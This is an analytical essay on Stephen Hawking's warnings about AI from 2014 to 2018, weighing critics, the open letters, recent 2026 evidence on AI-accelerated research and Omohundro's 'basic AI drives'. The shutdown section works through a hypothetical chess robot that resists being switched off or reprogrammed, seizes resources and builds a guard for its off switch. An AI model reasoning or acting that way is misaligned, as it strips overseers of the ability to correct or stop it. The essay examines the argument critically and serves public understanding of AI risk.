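Most of the disagreement in 2014 was about timing. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, told Ingham and Mollard, in *Artificial intelligence* (2014), that full AI would certainly not come in his lifetime. In an essay excerpted in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, pointed out that no program could pass a fourth-grade science test. He expected much of what is easy for a child to stay extremely difficult for software "for many years to come". His description of AI was fair at the time, but his example went out of date much sooner than he suggested.

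The critics had a stronger case about Moore's law, which Hawking used in 2001 and again in the *Financial Times* as if faster computers would naturally become intelligent. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, explains in an essay that Moore originally predicted only the number of components on a chip, which he expected to double every year from 1965 to 1975. Brooks notes that later versions track transistors, switching speed or memory. None of these measures intelligence. The 18-month doubling time was also optimistic. Over 18 years it gives 12 doublings, or a factor of about 4,000. In 2015 Intel's chief executive put the doubling time at nearer two and a half years, which gives a factor of about 150 over the same period.

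In *Artificial intelligence is a tool not a threat*, published on Robohub, Brooks describes a robot that could detect a person in its way and learn a task from a person, but had no concept of a person that covered both cases. A faster processor would not have given the robot that concept.

Brooks also questioned whether Hawking was qualified to judge. In *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017), he says that Hawking and others who call AI an existential threat "don't work in AI themselves" and so do not know how hard it is to get a product working. Hawking did not work in AI, but Russell, who had signed the same article as Hawking, did.

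### Machines that redesign themselves

The second premise is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which in turn designs better AI. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion when it happens very fast. In 2015 Hawking said it could start when AI becomes better than humans at designing AI.

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI researcher in Paris, told Ingham and Mollard that Hawking had "no evidence" that technology would develop separately from humans. Etzioni thought the fear confused intelligence with autonomy. He wrote that expecting AI to pursue its own purposes is like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. But a machine does not need a will of its own to improve itself. People can give it the job of designing its successor, and AI companies are now trying to do that.

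Whether the process would keep accelerating depends on how much faster each new machine works and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Suppose the first redesign takes 12 months and each new machine works twice as fast as the last. If the improvements stay equally hard, the next three redesigns take six months, three months and six weeks. If each improvement is twice as hard as the one before, every redesign takes 12 months. Hawking assumed something like the first case without giving a reason.

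In 2014 there was almost nothing to test this against. Three AI companies have now supplied some evidence, and it is mixed.

In November 2026 the evaluation group METR, which had access to internal data at Anthropic, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This is the best evidence so far for Hawking's second premise, but outsiders cannot check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

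In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, also from November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its agents, AI systems that work on their own, completed research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They completed 46% of the tasks they were given in October, up from 23% in March. Success in October ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Despite the steep rise, an agent that fails more than half of such tasks is not yet better than people at designing AI.

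Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, Decrypt reported in October 2026 in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed its newest model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. In late November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The two statements may be compatible, because he used the term to mean AI that helps build its successors, and AI can do much of that work without making overall progress faster.

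AI is now helping to build better AI, but people still direct the work, and none of the three companies has shown that its AI has passed Hawking's threshold. METR estimated one increase in speed, but an "ever increasing rate" would require further increases, each coming sooner than the last.

### Evolution, culture and tools

The third premise is wrong as Hawking put it. Biological evolution does limit human bodies, but people also adapt by learning, and they pass on what they learn. *Smarter than us*, in the Otago Daily Times, describes Tegmark's distinction between the two. Bacteria can adapt only by evolving, whereas humans can rewrite their "software", such as their languages and skills, within a lifetime, though they are mostly stuck with the "hardware" of their bodies and brains. Hawking's speech system, for example, let him lecture again without any change to his genes.

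He knew this, since in 2001 he had wanted to connect computers directly to the brain. Even in the *Financial Times* interview, he expected genetic engineering to improve people faster than evolution could.

The premise can be repaired, because the argument holds as long as machines improve faster than people do. A new researcher takes more than 20 years to raise and educate, while a company can copy a trained AI model as soon as it has the computers to run it. Kurzweil doubted that even connecting brains to computers would be enough. He thought it would let people keep pace for a couple of decades, after which the biological part of a combined brain would hardly matter.

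### What being superseded would mean

Hawking told the BBC that machines would supersede humans and that AI could end the human race, which are different claims. Chess programs surpassed people long ago without harming chess players. Mathieu Lafourcade, an AI researcher at Montpellier, cited them when he told Ingham and Mollard that a machine can do something better than people without being more intelligent. A machine that was better at everything would be more serious, but it would still need some reason to hurt people, or at least to disregard them.

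Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, made this point in the BBC's report. He expected full AI within a few decades and said nobody could know whether a machine that exceeded human intelligence would help people, ignore them or "conceivably" destroy them. He thought a good outcome was more likely, and that humans would stay in charge for "a decently long time", but he gave no more argument for this view than Hawking had given for his warning.

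David Dowe, a computer scientist in Australia, agreed with Hawking in *Is Stephen Hawking right?* (2014), an article for The Conversation. He recalled that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had given a similar warning in 1967. Solomonoff expected machine intelligence to arrive suddenly, within about a month, and wanted many people to think about the dangers beforehand. Dowe also worried about machines that are not especially intelligent. People were already handing them responsibility for air traffic, missiles and share trading, and some blamed computer trading for the stock market crash of 1987. He thought such systems could go out of control without any conscious takeover, and could be so fast that people would struggle to turn them off.

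Bishop, a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, agreed with that much. He feared that badly designed autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict to catastrophe precisely because they lack human intelligence. In his view, AI could threaten humanity without surpassing it. Hawking had not yet explained why machines that did surpass humanity would harm people. He gave his reason the following year, in an argument about the machines' goals.

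## What he said about AI from 2015 to 2018

### The two open letters

In January 2015, a month after the BBC interview, Hawking signed an open letter that was much milder than his own warnings. It followed a conference that Tegmark's new organisation, the Future of Life Institute, had held in Puerto Rico at the start of the month. The signatories recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), mentions "potential pitfalls", but not extinction or machines that surpass people. An attached document proposed research topics, from law and economics to computer security.

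People who disagreed about Hawking's warnings signed the letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) listed over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers as signatories on 11 January, and the total later passed 11,000. They included Russell, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had led the revival of neural networks. Oren Etzioni also signed, though he had publicly rejected Hawking's fears the year before. Elon Musk, another signatory, gave $10 million for research of this kind on 15 January, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons.

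The second letter, in July, was about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. It was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015). The definition includes an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who fit a description, but excludes cruise missiles because a person chooses their targets.

The letter, which Stop Killer Robots (2015) reproduces, calls for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The signatories thought such weapons were feasible within years, and that an arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead. Unlike nuclear weapons, these need no rare materials, so they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough to reach terrorists and warlords. Nearly 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed the letter, including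 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive.

The signatories compared their ban to those on chemical and biological weapons, which chemists and biologists had supported. But their own argument makes a ban look hard to enforce, because inspectors would struggle to find a weapon that needs no rare materials and differs from a legal drone mainly in its software.

### Competence and the anthill

Hawking's own statements that year were mostly about the longer term. At the Zeitgeist conference in London, he said computers would overtake humans within 100 years and that people would then have to make sure they had "goals aligned with ours", according to *Stephen Hawking on A.I*. He explained what he meant in October, in written answers to Reddit users.

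Users had been posting questions since 27 July. Hawking chose the ones he felt able to answer, according to the moderators' announcement, archived as Hawking's *Science AMA Series* (2023). CNN Money counted more than 9,000 questions and 11 answers in *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA*. Six of the answers dealt with AI, and Tegmark (2015) reprinted them with the full questions in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*.

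The first question came from a teacher whose students in AI classes kept bringing up *The Terminator*. The teacher told them the real danger was that AI, like other complicated code, does unexpected things in unusual cases. The teacher wrote that software has no evil motives and only optimises a function that people gave it.

Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented his view. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. A superintelligence would be extremely good at achieving its goals, so people would be in trouble if its goals were not aligned with theirs. He compared this to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without hating ants.

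Hawking and the teacher described nearly the same fault. If people write the function badly, the software pursues something they did not want. In an ordinary program, somebody fixes the bug. Hawking worried about the same mistake in a system so capable that nobody could stop it.

The anthill comparison is too gloomy in one respect, because people design AI, unlike ants with engineers, and can try to give it goals that take humans into account. Hawking asked the teacher to encourage students to work on giving AI such goals.

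### Why an AI might resist being switched off

Hawking doubted that an AI with the wrong goals would leave people alone. His reason came from Steve Omohundro, an American AI researcher, who had argued that even harmless-looking goals would lead to harmful behaviour. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) presents the argument, and the transcript of a 2008 talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), gives a shorter version.

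Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot. He assumed only that it has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. Suppose it tries to win as many games as possible and wins ten a day, and its owner is about to switch it off for good. If it allows this, it wins no more games. If it resists, suppose it has a 1% chance of playing for another 1,000 days and winning 10,000 more games. Resisting is then worth 100 wins on average, so it is the better choice even though nobody gave the robot a wish to live.

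By the same reasoning, the robot should take more computing power and energy, because both would help it win. Harm to people would not affect this choice, since the goal does not mention them. The robot should also resist being reprogrammed to play draughts, because it would then win fewer chess games. Hawking did not mention this last step in his answers, but it is important because it would make a badly chosen goal hard to correct.

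Almost any other goal could replace chess in this argument. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might use up the Earth to build computers for the job.

One Reddit user, a biologist, thought Hawking was treating AI like a new species. Living things compete for resources because billions of years of natural selection favoured the ones that reproduced most. AI had not evolved this way, so the biologist saw no reason to suppose it would be interested in reproducing.

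Hawking accepted the point about evolution. An AI that people design, he replied, can have any goals at all. But he added, crediting Omohundro, that an extremely intelligent AI would "probably develop a drive to survive and acquire more resources" as a step towards whatever goal it had. Evolution made animals want these things for their own sake, whereas an AI would need them only as means. This answers the objection. It does not answer the rest of the biologist's question, which was why the threat should outweigh the benefits of creating "a sort of benevolent God". (Hawking gave the same passage in reply to another user who had asked whether AI would have a will to survive.)

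The argument is weaker if designers can counteract the drives, which Omohundro described as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The chess robot's designers could deduct 10,001 wins if it ever touched its off switch, more than it could gain by touching it. Omohundro doubted that such barriers would work, because a capable system would look for ways around them. The robot might, for example, build a second robot to guard the switch.

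The argument also assumes that the system plans far ahead. If a program's only goal is to answer one question and stop, surviving beyond that does little to help it. Omohundro thought self-improving systems would become more consistent over time, since inconsistency wastes resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles for ever. But a system can be consistent and still have goals that don't extend beyond its current task, so companies have some choice about whether to build the kind of AI Omohundro described.

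In a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its 2026 models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

### When it would happen, and who would benefit

Another Reddit user asked whether Hawking was warning about current AI or saying that people should prepare early for something in the distant future. He replied, "The latter." He wrote that researchers did not agree on when human-level AI would arrive, and that people should not trust anyone who claimed to be certain that it would or would not come in their lifetime. He said that making it beneficial might take decades of research, so that work should start at once.

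The World Economic Forum's reprint of Hawking's answers distorts this one. It shortens the question to whether people should watch out for the threats "right now or only in the distant future", but keeps his reply, "The latter". In the reprint, Hawking appears to be telling people not to worry yet, when he had agreed that they should prepare early.

His argument for starting early does not require predicting when human-level AI will arrive. If the research takes 30 years and human-level AI is 40 years away, people can wait ten years at most, and if AI is 20 years away, they are already late. The argument's weak point is that it assumes people can do useful research on a machine before they know how it will work. Hawking did not discuss this assumption.

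Asked about unemployment, he said that if machines produced everything people needed, the result would depend on how people shared the wealth. Everyone could live in "luxurious leisure", or most people could end up "miserably poor" if the owners of the machines lobbied successfully against redistribution. He thought the trend so far was towards the second outcome, with technology "driving ever-increasing inequality", but he gave no figures. This danger would exist even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted.

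### The speech in Cambridge and the 2017 remarks

On 19 October 2016 Hawking opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million centre that Cambridge runs with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. According to the transcript in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, he welcomed the change from studying history, "which, let's face it, is mostly the history of stupidity". He said that powerful AI would turn out to be "either the best, or the worst thing" in human history, and that nobody yet knew which. He recalled that in 2014 he and a few others had called for more research, and said he was "very glad that someone was listening to me!"

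Much of the speech was familiar, but he also warned that AI could bring "new ways for the few to oppress the many" and could develop "a will of its own" in conflict with people's. The second claim is less precise than the one he had made on Reddit. Omohundro's chess robot causes trouble by pursuing the goal its designers gave it, without developing a will of its own.

In November 2017 Hawking said in a video address to the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, that AI could be the "worst event in the history of our civilization" if people failed to prepare for the risks. Mind Matters' *Stephen Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* quotes that phrase without its context. Hawking also called himself an optimist who believed AI could work in harmony with people. He said that nobody could know whether AI would help people infinitely, sideline them or destroy them. Rollo Carpenter had told the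 BBC almost the same thing in 2014, in reply to Hawking.

Hawking was gloomier in an interview that *Wired* published the same month, where he feared that AI might replace humans altogether. People already design computer viruses, he reasoned, so somebody would design an AI that improves and copies itself, creating a new form of life that outperforms humans. This sounds like the competing species that the biologist had objected to, except that a person creates it on purpose. Giving AI safe goals would not help much against someone who wanted to give it dangerous ones.

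### The chapter in *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*

Hawking's last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, came out in October 2018, seven months after his death. He was working on it when he died, and his family and colleagues completed it with material from his archive. Its chapter on AI, *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, consists largely of passages from earlier texts, some of which he had signed but probably not written. Two paragraphs on the progress of AI research follow the January 2015 letter almost sentence by sentence.

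Some of the changes are substantial:

| Subject | Earlier text | 2018 chapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI's goals | Reddit, 2015: the anthill, then Omohundro's argument about survival and resources | The anthill, without Omohundro's argument |
| Automation | Reddit, 2015: "ever-increasing inequality" so far | May bring "both great prosperity and equality" |
| When computers overtake humans | Zeitgeist, 2015: within 100 years | "Likely" within a hundred years, if Moore's law continues |
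| Ending disease and poverty | January 2015 letter: "not unfathomable" | "Possible" |
| Humans staying in charge | Carpenter, 2014: for "a decently long time" | "Others believe" this, but Hawking is "not so sure" |

Omitting Omohundro's argument weakens the chapter most. Readers learn that an AI with the wrong goals would be dangerous, but not why so many different goals could lead to conflict. The chapter keeps the line about "a will of its own", which is easier to dismiss than Omohundro's argument. The sentence about equality nearly reverses what Hawking had told Reddit, without explanation. He may have changed his mind, or it may be an editing error.

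The chapter also has a fuller argument that computers can in principle match human intelligence. Hawking saw no significant difference between how an earthworm's brain works and how a computer computes, and he thought evolution implies that there is no difference in kind between a worm's brain and a human's. Someone who agrees with Penrose would reject the first claim, or say that evolution produced something new between worms and humans.

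Discussing autonomous weapons, Hawking cites the 2010 "Flash Crash", a sudden stock-market fall that he blames on computerised trading, and asks what a similar failure would look like in defence. He also discusses a report to the European Parliament that recommended a kill switch for every robot, and remarks that a switch did not help the crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, "but that was fiction".

In 2001, Hawking said direct connections between brains and computers were urgently needed as a defence against AI. In the chapter, he presents them as a way to communicate, and no longer as a defence. He compares electrodes on the skull to "looking through frosted glass", and says implants work better but risk infection.

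His main advice was to plan ahead. People made many mistakes with fire before they invented the fire extinguisher, but with nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and "strong artificial intelligence" there may be only one chance to get things right. That risk is a better reason for early research than any forecast, if the first serious failure really would be impossible to recover from.

### Whether he was qualified to speak about AI

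The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, used to give an annual "Luddite" award for opposing technology. ITIF (2015) named Hawking in two of its ten nominations, one for "alarmists" about AI and one for people who wanted to ban autonomous weapons. The alarmists won a public vote with 27%. ITIF (2016) argued that their warnings would frighten policymakers and discourage investment in AI, though its president, Robert Atkinson, said that Hawking and Musk were not personally Luddites.

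The award did not fit the January letter, which called for more research and described AI's potential benefits as "huge". The warnings did not scare off investors either. Hawking noted "enormous levels of investment" in his speech nine months later, and far more money has gone into AI since.

Others complained that he did not know the subject. Mind Matters, a website that defends "human exceptionalism", argued that he and other famous people who worried about AI ignored basic obstacles, such as the impossibility of designing an intelligence greater than one's own. Hawking had already answered this on Reddit, saying that humans evolved to be smarter than their ape-like ancestors and that Einstein was smarter than his parents. Neither example involves design, so chess programs that beat their programmers would have been a better one.

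The science writer Michael Brooks, reviewing *Brief Answers* for the *New Statesman*, found its remarks about AI "curiously prosaic" and full of "odd truisms", as quoted in Mind Matters. That is fair to much of the chapter, because a good deal of it came from a letter that had to be acceptable to thousands of signatories.

The best reply to the complaint about expertise is that Hawking's main claims did not depend on his own authority. He took the argument about survival and resources from an AI researcher and said so. Russell, his co-author in 2014, shared the concern and collaborated on the Leverhulme Centre, according to the University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence*. *AI Magazine* printed the January letter as *Letter to the Editor* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015) under the names of ten people who worked in AI, and Hawking was not one of them.

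The signatures are weaker evidence, because Etzioni could sign the letter without believing in the danger. The complaint does apply to Hawking's use of Moore's law to predict intelligence. His position on Reddit was easier to defend, because he declined to give a date.

### The "last warning"

News sites still repeat Hawking's warnings. In September 2026 the British site LADbible ran a story under a headline saying that his "last warning to humanity" was starting to come true. The story, which survives in Russian translation as ИноСМИ's *Угроза для человечества* (2026), was a response to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who thought AI companies were not taking the dangers seriously enough.

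The warning in the LADbible story comes from Hawking's BBC interview in December 2014, which LADbible calls one of his last. He lived for more than three years after it, and gave all his answers and speeches from Reddit to the Web Summit during those years. Further down, LADbible acknowledges that there is no evidence that existing systems can redesign themselves without control or destroy civilisation.

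His last publication on AI was the chapter in *Brief Answers*. He describes the future as a race between the power of technology and the wisdom with which people use it, and writes, "Let's make sure that wisdom wins." The chapter closes with the joke he had told John Oliver about the computer that makes sure nobody can unplug it.
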